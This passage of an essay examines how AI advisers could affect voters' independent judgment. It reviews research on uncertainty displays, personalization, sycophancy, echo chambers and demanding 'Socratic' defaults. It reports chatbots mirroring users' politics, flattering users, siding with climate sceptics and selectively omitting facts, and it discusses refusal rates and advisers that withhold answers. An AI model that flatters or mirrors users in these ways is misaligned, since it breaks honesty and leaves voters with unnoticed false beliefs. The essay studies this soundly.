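A warning helps if it appears mainly when the answer is likely to be wrong. Making people more cautious about everything is easy but not very useful. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people became better at telling good advice from bad after learning how likely an answer was to be correct, or how uncertain the system was about that case. They also cite a finding that inconsistencies within one explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically.

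If a chatbot says it is 70% sure of each of 100 statements about candidates' voting records, about 70 of them should be true. If only 50 are, giving the figure misleads voters more than leaving it out would. Auditors can check such figures where records exist, but nobody can check a stated probability that borrowing for a tram is worth it, because that is a matter of values.

Low stated uncertainty also doesn't rule out a shared error. If five companies' models all learned the wrong cost from the same article, each could report it with confidence.

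### What a display for voters would have to explain

For the tram, a useful display might begin with the disputed cost: "Four models gave €200 million, all relying on the council's 2023 estimate. The fifth gave €400 million, citing this year's audit." Showing only the 4–1 split would favour the older figure. With the sources included, the resident can see that the five answers come from only two sources and that the minority's is newer.

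The display would also have to show how much disagreement to expect. Good advisers normally disagree sometimes, but a narrow majority is weaker evidence than a wide one. If the company has tested the panel on similar questions, it could report how often majorities of that size were right. It should not calculate this figure from the formula for independent advisers, which ignores shared errors and would therefore make unanimous verdicts look too reliable. Sasahara and colleagues add that when a minority answer points to a serious risk, the warning should stay visible even if the display combines the answers into one.

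Voters also need the reasons for a disagreement, and a debate between two AI systems may supply them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims (2025)* reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after such a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better, even among people with strong prior beliefs. The experiment tested factual claims under controlled conditions with English speakers in the United States.

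For questions of value, the display should leave out the count. If all five models favour the tram because they care more about traffic than about debt, their agreement reflects how companies trained them. Showing it would pressure the resident to conform without giving her a reason to favour the tram. It would help her more to read that the models agree on the costs, and that the choice depends on how much debt she is willing to accept for a better service.

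Someone still has to sort each disagreement into facts, forecasts and values, and many questions involve all three. Whether a tram is too expensive depends on its price, how many people will use it and what else the city could do with the money. Sasahara and colleagues limit their method to questions with a correct answer, and argue that an AI system should not decide alone which questions those are. Residents might never check a wrong figure for the tram's cost if the system classified it as a matter of opinion. If the system classified the choice between debt and better transport as a matter of fact, it would present the majority answer among the models as correct.

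## Do personalized advisers protect independence or create echo chambers?

How much debt a resident should accept for a better tram service depends on her values, so a panel of models cannot settle the question for her. She could instead describe her values to an adviser, which would work out which option fits them. This is a form of steerable pluralism, in which the user or the operator (the company running the product) specifies the perspective a model takes. It could protect her independence only if she, rather than the operator, specifies that perspective.

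### Four ways to personalize advice

| Form | What the adviser adapts to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated values | Priorities the voter gives it | She says that traffic matters more to her than debt |
| Selected perspective | A viewpoint she picks | She asks how a fiscal conservative would see the tram |
| Memory | Her past conversations | The adviser has stored her complaint about taxes last March |
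| Inferred identity | Politics it guesses from what she writes | It treats her as a conservative because of her views on abortion |

A voter who states her values or selects a perspective knows what the adviser is adapting to. She may not know if it adapts to stored conversations she has forgotten, or to its inferences about her, which she usually can't see. Selecting a perspective also lets her hear the case for one she rejects.

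### Reasoning from the voter's own values

The argument for a steerable adviser is that it need not apply its developer's values to every user. Suppose an adviser scores a tram line and a bus expansion from 0 to 10 on traffic and on the city's finances. The tram gets 8 for traffic and 4 for finances, and the buses get 4 and 7. The adviser weights these scores by each resident's priorities, much as a voting advice application does. For a resident who gives traffic 70% of the weight, the tram scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 and the buses score 4.9. For a resident who gives traffic 30%, the tram scores 5.2 and the buses score 6.1. The two residents get opposite recommendations, and each can defend hers with priorities she chose. If the developer had fixed the weights, both would have received the same recommendation.

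Everyone's advice still relies on the same facts behind the scores. Suppose the adviser has the wrong construction cost, and the tram should score only 2 for finances. The adviser recommends the tram to everyone who gives traffic more than about 43% of the weight, when the correct threshold is about 56%. If residents' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it recommends the tram to 57% of them instead of 44%. The error misleads only the 13% whose weights fall between the two thresholds, but it pushes all of them towards the tram. That could reverse the vote, even though every resident got advice based on her own values.

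Personalized advisers don't guarantee personal independence either. A resident who states her priorities and copies the result has supplied the values but left the weighing to the adviser. She can defend the result only if the adviser has shown her the scores and she has considered them.

### How agreement adds confidence without knowledge

An adviser that adapts to a voter's conclusions cannot correct them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how this could mislead even a perfectly rational user. Their model has three steps:

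1. The user forms a guess from limited evidence and tells the chatbot.
2. An impartial chatbot would ignore the guess and draw further evidence from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws evidence as it would look if the guess were true.
3. The user assumes that the evidence is impartial and updates her belief correctly by the rules of probability.

With each round she becomes surer of her guess, although the new evidence contains nothing except the guess itself. Across all users, the average belief stays where it was:

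average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀),

where h is a hypothesis, d₀ the evidence users began with and d₁ what the chatbot added.

A simplified case shows both effects. One resident thinks there is a 60% chance that the tram is the better option, and another thinks there is a 40% chance. The adviser shows each of them five findings that support her view, each 1.5 times as likely if that view is correct as if it is wrong. The supporter's estimate rises to 92% and the opponent's falls to 8%. Their average estimate is still 50%, so it is no more accurate than before.

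Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people and a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave participants more sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
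|---|---|---|
| At random among those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm guesses. The harm came from what the chatbot left out. The confirming sequences all obeyed the true rule, so a fact-checker would have found no error in them.

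The puzzle exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it leads most people to a wrong first guess, whereas a voter's first opinion may be right. The task was also abstract, had only three rounds and gave people no reason to care about the answer. The confidence figures are less certain because 16% of people who saw random sequences dropped out before the final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences confirmed their guess.

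### From one confident voter to a camp with the same error

An adviser that perfectly reflected each voter's own opinion would not change the result of an election. If all 1,001 voters in the earlier example used it, their errors would stay independent and the majority would be right as often as before. But the adviser would not correct anyone's mistakes, and voters who had become sure of a mistaken view would be harder for other people to persuade.

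Voters come to share errors when an adviser responds to their camp instead of their individual opinions. Suppose 200 of the 1,001 voters follow an adviser that guesses their politics and tells each of two camps what its members usually think about the tram. The larger camp's usual view is wrong and the smaller camp's is right. The majority of all 1,001 voters is still right about 92% of the time if the camps have 120 and 80 followers, but only about 8% of the time if they have 160 and 40.

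An adviser can have a similar effect without giving a verdict, by choosing which facts to tell each person. In the earlier example, support for the tram falls from 60% to 48% once everyone knows that construction would close the main shopping street. If the adviser mentions the closure only to opponents, support stays at 60%, and the supporters who would have switched all make the same mistake.

### An audit of six systems

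How much current chatbots adapt to a user's politics varies with the topic and the company. The most detailed evidence comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (September 2026), in which the political scientist Joan Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. Each simulated user revealed an opinion over several messages, asked a direct question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for an answer. The scripts were identical except for the user's views.

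Two language models scored the answers. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if the system took no position, even if it set out both sides at length. For abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. For climate change, 10 means the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans.

| System | Abortion: refused | Abortion: lowest and highest average by user group | Climate: average for strong sceptics and for strong accepters of the evidence |
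|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 | 9.98 and 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 | 9.97 and 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 | 9.97 and 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 | 6.78 and 8.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | (too few answers) | 9.82 and 9.94 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | (no answers) | 9.47 and 10.00 |

On abortion, GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position and shifted it towards the user's view. DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok rarely took one, but matched the user's view when they did. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it gave those conservatives were liberal, so it did not always agree with them.

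On climate change, four of the six systems gave sceptics practically the same answer as everyone else, but Grok and Gemma gave the correct answer least often to sceptics, the people most likely to be mistaken. Grok scored 9.64 when it had no information about the user, but between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics took their side outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Gemma stayed close to the consensus when it took a position, but it took one in only about half of its answers to sceptics.

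All six systems condemned Nazism even when the user sympathized with it, and all six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that the systems can adapt to any opinion, and that developers' choices determine which opinions they don't adapt to. An outsider cannot tell which of those choices were deliberate.

An AI adviser can mirror a user's politics even if it refuses to give a verdict. DeepSeek declined most direct questions about abortion, but only after it had replied to the user's own statements. The last of those replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. A test that counts refusals as neutral, or 5, would miss this mirroring as well as changes between versions. Scored that way, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 had similar averages on abortion (5.10 and 4.72), even though Grok 3 mirrored users on both sides and Grok 4.3 mirrored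 only conservatives.

Timoneda's audit has some weaknesses. Its scores came from two of the systems under test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, although the main results held with either judge alone. Estimates for systems that mostly refuse rest on few answers. The simulated users stated their opinion on the topic they asked about, a stronger signal than most voters would give. Timoneda reached the commercial models through their APIs, so the audit may not match what voters see in an app. The Princeton audit of real ChatGPT accounts before the midterms found only slight mirroring of the user's party.

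Even so, the systems correctly guessed each user's general ideology from those statements. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules on political answers don't cover how a chatbot should treat someone whose politics it has inferred.

### What memory adds

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how real conversation histories affect the advice models give. Over two weeks, 38 American students each asked a study chatbot about 90 everyday questions. The researchers then gave several models the full history, a short profile based on it, or neither, and asked for advice on personal conflicts. They measured how often the advice avoided saying that the user had done anything wrong.

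User profiles made three of the five models more agreeable: Gemini 2.5 Pro by 45%, Claude Sonnet 4 by 33% and GPT-4.1 Mini by 16%. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversation history but did not change significantly with a profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either, so memory does not necessarily make a model flatter its users. Some models became more agreeable even when the conversation history was synthetic and belonged to no user, which suggests that long conversations alone can have this effect.

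The students rated how well explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Explanations written with a student's history moved closer to her views only if the model had inferred those views accurately. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. In those cases, mirroring rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Inferring a voter's politics more accurately could therefore make an adviser less independent of her. The sample was small, and the researchers did not test whether the explanations changed anyone's opinion.

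### Do people's opinions become more extreme?

Early evidence suggested that users' own queries can contribute to echo chambers. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, a study from Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 people research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot that drew on the same balanced documents. The share of queries favouring the participant's own view exceeded the share opposing it by 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and by about 15 points with the chatbot. The gap may have been larger with the chatbot because people reveal more of their opinions in full sentences than in keywords.

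But participants' attitudes did not change significantly, and the chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than those of search engine users. The chatbot users did, however, judge new articles more by whether they agreed with them.

A second experiment added chatbots with a built-in slant. When the slant matched the user's view, the gap between favourable and unfavourable queries grew to 43 points, and attitudes hardened slightly. A chatbot slanted against the user's view barely changed what people asked, although their essays became somewhat more balanced. Adding links to sources made little difference, because people clicked fewer than one link per session on average.

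These chatbots are old, and later research has tested more directly how agreement affects beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. Batista and Griffiths report that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no such effect on political attitudes in that research, and that only models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge users sometimes did.

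Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the strongest evidence against the echo-chamber theory. They asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or went straight to the final decision.

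The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It offered about eight arguments for the user's leaning for every five against it, and it flattered users in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but it still did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the opposite.

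People probably converged because even a one-sided answer contains something new. A resident who favours the tram may already know the eight arguments for it and change her mind because of one of the five against. This explanation is supported by tasks with a correct answer, where the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate. On matters of preference, nobody can tell whether people converged because they learned something or because they absorbed the same chatbot's emphasis. Absorbing the same emphasis would reduce echo chambers but again give the electorate a common source of error.

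Political positions may also be harder to shift than a leaning someone has just formed about an investment, and Kim and colleagues detected no change in political positions in their experiment.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less reassuring. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users wrote more liberal comments and conservative users wrote more conservative ones. The shift was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Hostility fell over the same period. Comments that seemed to be AI-assisted were especially likely to echo the post they answered.

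The researchers had to infer AI use from writing style, and something else that changed in the same period may explain the results, although they checked for alternatives such as the 2022 midterms. A person who posts an AI-written comment may not believe all of it. The study still suggests that the effects of agreement could add up across a platform even if a single conversation changes little.

### When the model moves and the user does not

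Sometimes the chatbot changes its position more than the person does. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider controversial topics, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. Some read a fixed statement, and others debated a chatbot that had taken a position. The debaters' opinions hardly changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Personal information about the user increased both shifts, and personal stories were especially likely to trigger them.

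This weakens the claim that a personalized chatbot easily radicalizes its users. It also exposes a fault in any adviser meant to present the strongest opposing case. By the end of the conversation, it may have abandoned that case, and the user could mistake this for evidence that she was right.

Chatbots may accept some users' arguments more readily than others'. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, replayed 5,376 human debates to language models and ran nearly 150,000 simulated ones. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, both might oppose a tax rise, the left-leaning user because it burdens workers and the right-leaning user because it extends the power of the state.

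Elbouanani and colleagues found that models favored left-leaning users, but Timoneda found the opposite for Grok and Claude and cites a study in which models accommodated conservatives more than liberals. Elbouanani and colleagues counted how often a model endorsed an argument, while Timoneda measured whether it took a position and which one. Elbouanani and colleagues also tested only four open models, all from the Qwen and Llama families. When they trained models further on different political texts, the preference for left-leaning users could largely disappear or reverse, so it is not a fixed property of the technology. But an imbalance in either direction would leave one side's mistakes uncorrected more often than the other's.

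### Adapting to values but not to factual beliefs

An adviser could accept a resident's view that traffic matters more than debt, but not her belief that the tram will cost €200 million. The climate results suggest this is feasible, since four systems kept to the evidence while talking to committed sceptics. Separating values from factual claims is harder when one statement contains both. If she says she hates wasteful projects like the tram, the adviser should accept her dislike of waste as a value and check whether the tram is wasteful.

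Auditors could test this by changing one thing about simulated users at a time. If the users differ only in their priorities, the adviser's recommendation may change, but the cost it quotes for the tram should not. If they differ only in what they believe the tram costs, the recommendation and the quoted cost should both stay the same.

### Visible and editable profiles

A profile that the voter can read would show her why she is getting a particular answer. She could delete a guess that she is conservative and keep a note that she depends on buses. No published study appears to have tested whether such controls reduce mirroring or whether people would use them.

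Editing a profile also doesn't change what the adviser infers during the current conversation. The systems in Timoneda's audit needed only a few messages to infer a user's politics. A more informative control would show the personalized answer alongside an answer to the same question generated without any personal information. Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison, and students said that the two versions reflected their views differently about half the time. If the second answer mentions a drawback that the first doesn't, the voter can see what personalization left out.

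### Identical facts for everyone

The adviser could also give all users the same core facts before adapting anything to their values. Batista and Griffiths' puzzle offers some support for this. People did best when the chatbot chose its examples without regard to their guesses, about twice as well as those whose chatbot set out to contradict them. Voters may likewise need an impartial selection of evidence more than an adviser that argues against them. In the tram example, all residents would see the cost, the passenger forecasts, the street closure and the districts with few buses, whatever they thought of the project.

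A common list protects voters from errors that only their own camp shares, but it exposes everyone to any mistakes in the list. In the scoring example, one wrong cost reversed the vote. Still, a common list, like the published tables of voting advice applications, is easier to correct than what an adviser tells each side privately.

The list cannot contain everything that matters to each person. A resident who uses a wheelchair needs to know about step-free stops, so the adviser should add that information. It should also tell her what it has added and show it to anyone else who asks.

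## Will citizens choose advisers that make them think?

Lists of core facts, opposing cases, questions and panels of models help a resident only if she uses them. If one adviser withholds its answer until she has thought about the tram, she can close it and ask a chatbot that answers at once. Experiments seldom capture this, because researchers usually pay participants to finish, while voters aren't paid to use an adviser. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for example, Cheng, Lee and colleagues paid participants $2.50 for a 12-minute survey and $4 for a 20-minute one that included a live conversation with a chatbot.

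Suppose users can switch off an adviser's questioning mode, and the mode works as well as the designs that made people pause in the food experiment. Those designs cut the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%. If only a quarter of users leave the mode on, the share among all users falls to 0.25 × 48% + 0.75 × 64% = 60%. In the example of 1,001 voters, 200 of whom consult the adviser, 120 would then copy its error. The majority would be right in about 14% of such cases, compared with 43% if all 200 had left the mode on and 8% if none had. This estimate may be optimistic, because the people who leave the mode on are probably those who enjoy demanding thought and would have questioned the adviser anyway, and because participants in the food experiment generally least liked and trusted the designs that helped them most.

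### Stated preferences

People give up nothing when they tell a researcher what they would like. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts with news headlines and asked which post in each pair they trusted more and which they would rather read. The researchers varied the outlet (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News"), the named author (a human, an AI or none), the topic, the political slant and the apparent number of people who had engaged with the post.

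Because many people think of machines as neutral, the researchers expected participants to rate news attributed to AI below outlets on their own side but above outlets on the other side. Participants did strongly prefer outlets on their own side, but they rated AI-attributed news as negatively as outlets on the other side. This held for both divisive and uncontroversial topics, regardless of what participants already thought of AI.

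Designers therefore can't assume the public will trust an AI adviser to be neutral just because it is a machine. But "AI News" was an unknown name competing with famous ones, and someone who opens a chatbot to ask about candidates has already decided to consult an AI. The result probably applies better to people who don't yet use chatbots for politics than to those who do.

People can also say they want one thing and pick another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want with a personal problem. They cared much less about getting understanding and validation from an AI system than from someone close to them. Another 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged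 them. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

Over a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who used an agreeable chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than did those who used a neutral or challenging one. Still, more than 45% chose a chatbot that did not simply agree with them. All these conversations concerned personal matters, and people may want something different from political advice, such as facts about a city budget rather than comfort about a quarrel.

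### Ratings after use

Users rate conversations they have actually had, but they may enjoy one that misled them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in three experiments with 2,405 participants, reported in an expanded version of their paper that was published in *Science* under the same title. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated its answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

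Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether an adviser is balanced may not reveal that it flatters them. In another experiment, researchers showed people the same reply but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI thought less of it, but it changed their judgments just as much.

Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so these experiments compared approving and disapproving chatbots, without a neutral one. The ratings therefore show that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that tells them they are wrong. The gap in ratings might be much smaller if the alternative were a balanced adviser.

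Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined ratings from ordinary use of Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values. They call this disempowerment potential. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could misinform her about the endangered species there, press her to put the economy above nature, or draft a public comment that does not express her position.

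Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own gave much lower ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that this second group often expressed regret, while people with a false belief may not know they have one. A voter might therefore give a chatbot a low rating for pushing her into a choice she regrets, but a high one for telling her a wrong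 construction cost that she believes.

Only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful answer. The riskiest conversations were also mostly about relationships, lifestyle and health. But the difference between noticed and unnoticed harm probably applies to politics too, since voters seldom discover that a figure they were given was wrong.

### Choices, free and costly

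*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* used three online studies to examine what people select in political conversations on ChatGPT. It reports little sign that people wrote prompts to get support for their own views, and no sign that they avoided opposing ones. But when 970 people received answers that agreed with them, contradicted them or gave both sides, they found the contradicting answers least credible and then looked for more material on their own side. When another 495 people chose among previews of arguments, they picked more that supported their views than opposed them. Across the studies, people who readily accepted that they might be wrong were more open to information of either kind.

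A voter may ask a fair question and start looking for reassurance only after an unwelcome reply. An adviser that leads with the strongest opposing case may therefore lose that voter to a chatbot that offers reassurance.

Participants sacrificed nothing in making these choices. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, studied a similar choice that did require a sacrifice. They asked 608 American Democrats and Republicans to choose between three minutes of conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and a period of reflecting on their own death. The period began at ten minutes, then grew longer each time a participant chose the conversation and shorter each time she chose the reflection, until the researchers found the length at which she was indifferent. Participants had to carry out the last option they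 picked, which gave them a reason to choose honestly.

For half the participants, the conversation partner was a real person, and on average they would have thought about death for up to 9.65 minutes to avoid a three-minute conversation. For the others, the partner was an AI playing a typical member of the other party, and the average was 5.06 minutes. People were much less reluctant to talk with the AI, but on average they still preferred thinking about death to talking with it for the same length of time.

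The averages probably exaggerate most people's reluctance. Dividing the difference between them by the reported effect size (4.59/0.34) gives a standard deviation of about 13.5 minutes, larger than either average, so a minority who would accept almost anything to avoid the conversation must account for much of the total. A further experiment with 1,069 people supports this. When both options lasted three minutes, 61% of those who had just chatted with a bot about cats and dogs chose to talk with a real member of the other party, compared with 67% of those who had just spent five minutes with an AI from that party.

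A short conversation with a machine can make people slightly more willing to face a human opponent. This effect may not last. The researchers measured willingness immediately after the conversation, and in a separate experiment most of the warmth towards the other party faded within a week. The AI in these experiments also explained the other party's views rather than testing participants' reasons, and people might enjoy being tested less. Researchers could use the same procedure to measure how many minutes of a dull task voters would accept to avoid an adviser that questions them before it answers.

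### Evidence that people want balance

Some studies suggest a large demand for less partisan information. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, ran large field experiments that let people customise how an event was reported. A significant fraction wanted news that matched their politics, but the vast majority kept asking for less opinionated and more factual versions. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it records what people kept reading. It also fits the high approval of balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' study.

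The topic also affects which news people choose. In *News from the Other Side*, Mummolo offered partisans pairs of news items and found that they relied less on an outlet's politics when the topic was relevant to them. A tenant may read an argument she dislikes if it concerns her own rent. An adviser's manner also matters. Hruschka and Appel (2026) report that people who argued with a chatbot were more willing to talk with opponents again, whether human or AI, if the chatbot had listened actively and been receptive.

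But a preference for balance doesn't show that people will put in extra effort. A factual article takes no longer to read than an opinionated one, so someone may prefer it and still abandon an adviser that asks her four questions. The evidence from news therefore supports overviews and common lists of facts more than it supports a Socratic mode.

Usage records from the study modes that some chatbots offer students would be more relevant to predicting whether citizens would use a Socratic mode. Companies can see how many people turn a study mode on, how many turn it off halfway through a task, and how many come back to it. Even if many students keep using the mode, use would probably be somewhat lower among voters, who don't have exams to pass.

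Questionnaire tools show that many people will voluntarily work through political questions under the right conditions. Wahl-O-Mat asks users to respond to 38 statements and is still popular, but it rewards them with a ranking of parties at the end. An adviser that asks for as much effort and then declines to say anything definite offers no such reward.

### Should anyone make voters think?

Any attempt to get more people to use demanding advisers faces the objection that an adult who asks for an answer should get one. If a resident would rather spend the evening with her children than compare passenger forecasts, an adviser that requires her to reflect puts its developer's priorities above hers.

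Sharma and colleagues' account of disempowerment partly supports this objection. They hold that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars after GPS arrived, is harmful only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. They also warn that an AI can disempower a user by replacing her values with others, even with good intentions. A critic could say that an adviser does this when it decides she ought to deliberate.

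The usual reply is that every default shapes judgment. When a chatbot answers in one paragraph, its developer, not the citizen, has decided how long the answer should be, what comes first and whether it mentions an objection. Some default is therefore unavoidable, but that is no reason to prefer one that requires more thought.

The justification for an adviser that makes residents reason by default depends on whom the default is meant to protect. It is paternalistic if the aim is to benefit the resident herself, but not if the aim is to prevent an error shared by many voters, because a wrong result binds the whole city, including people who never used the adviser. Concern for other residents justifies imposing the effort only if it makes shared errors less likely, and spreading voters across several models might reduce those errors as much without requiring any effort from voters.

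The objection also has more force when a voter cannot easily avoid the effort.

| Measure | Who faces the extra effort | How a voter can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding default | Everyone who leaves the setting alone | Change the setting or the adviser |
| Short answer with an optional challenge | Those who accept the challenge | Ignore it |
| Adviser run by a public body | Those who choose to use it | Use a commercial adviser |
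| Legal duty to challenge users | Users of every adviser the law covers | Stop asking chatbots about politics |

Suppose 10% of voters would turn on a questioning mode, and 40% would turn it off if it were already on. Turning it on by default would then raise use from 10% to 60%. One objection is that this works through inertia, so many of those who end up deliberating never chose to. Defenders can answer that people would also get instant verdicts through inertia if those were the default. A fairer default would be the mode that people keep after trying both for a few weeks. The off switch should be easy to find, but using it should not remove the adviser's other safeguards. In NPR's test, most chatbots gave a list of candidates once a voter claimed to be short of time.

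The adviser could give the resident the tram's cost and main effects in four sentences, then offer a one-minute argument against the way she is leaning. She gets what she asked for, so the remaining objection is that the offers are nagging, and a "don't ask again" button would address that. An answer that stops after four sentences also influences her, by suggesting that nothing important remains to be said. However, the challenge comes after the advice, when she may have made up her mind, and the people who accept it are probably the most open-minded already. If the adviser offers a menu of arguments, people will tend to pick the ones they agree with, as they did with ChatGPT's previews. A single button that opens the best argument on each side would avoid this. The adviser could also ask which way she leans before it answers.

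An adviser run by a public body does not need to maximise the time people spend with it, and it could publish its sources as Wahl-O-Mat does. It imposes no effort on anyone who prefers another service. Critics can object on grounds of autonomy that the state would be using taxpayers' money to guide how citizens think about whether to re-elect the government. Defenders can reply that companies already provide such guidance by default and are not accountable to voters for it, but this is convincing only if ministers cannot influence the adviser's content. Because its use is voluntary, a public adviser may also attract mainly the educated and interested people who use questionnaire tools, and opposition supporters may distrust it from the start.

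Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy and propose that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release. These audits would burden developers, not voters. A law requiring every chatbot to challenge its users would be much harder to defend, because voters could avoid being challenged only by giving up chatbots for politics. Supporters of such a law could argue that an unregulated market also shapes voters' judgment, in whatever direction earns good ratings, but that is a reason to stop flattery, which a law can do without requiring chatbots to challenge voters.

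Legislators should also be sure which harm they mean to prevent. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot brought people's decisions closer together, and they saw no sign of this effect changing over the ten decisions each person made. Polarisation alone would therefore be a weak justification for a duty, and unnoticed false beliefs are a better one.

### What developers gain and lose

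Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt a chatbot and keep using it. But the 13% increase in their study is a rise in the average rating on a seven-point scale, not in the number of people who came back.

Sycophancy can also enter through training. Developers often train a chatbot partly with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts in which a user invited the chatbot to take over her judgment. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to pick one. The picked answers took over the user's judgment about as often as the full set did on average, even though the set often included better ones. The preference model did not favor such answers as strongly as users' thumbs up would suggest, but it did little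 to reduce them.

A demanding adviser can lose customers to a rival that demands less. In the example of the questioning mode, 40% of voters dislike the default. If half of them leave instead of changing the setting, the company loses a fifth of the people who ask it about politics. It may lose them for other purposes too, since few people want a separate chatbot for politics. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to go first. This is also the best commercial argument for a common rule, because customers would have no less demanding rival to switch to.

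Companies also have some incentives to offer advisers that make people think. In Chopra and colleagues' experiments, customisation made people more satisfied with their news, and most of them used it to get fewer opinions and more facts. A company whose adviser answers in this way may therefore please its customers as well as protect their judgment, and it gives politicians less reason to accuse it of bias. Longer conversations could bring in more money if the company sells advertising, but they raise its computing costs if customers pay a fixed subscription.

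By Anthropic's count, only about one in 10,000 US Claude conversations included a request for voting advice, so a company has little at stake in how its AI handles them. It could make those conversations more demanding and leave everything else as quick as before. But because there are so few of them, it has little to gain from doing this well unless journalists, auditors or regulators check.
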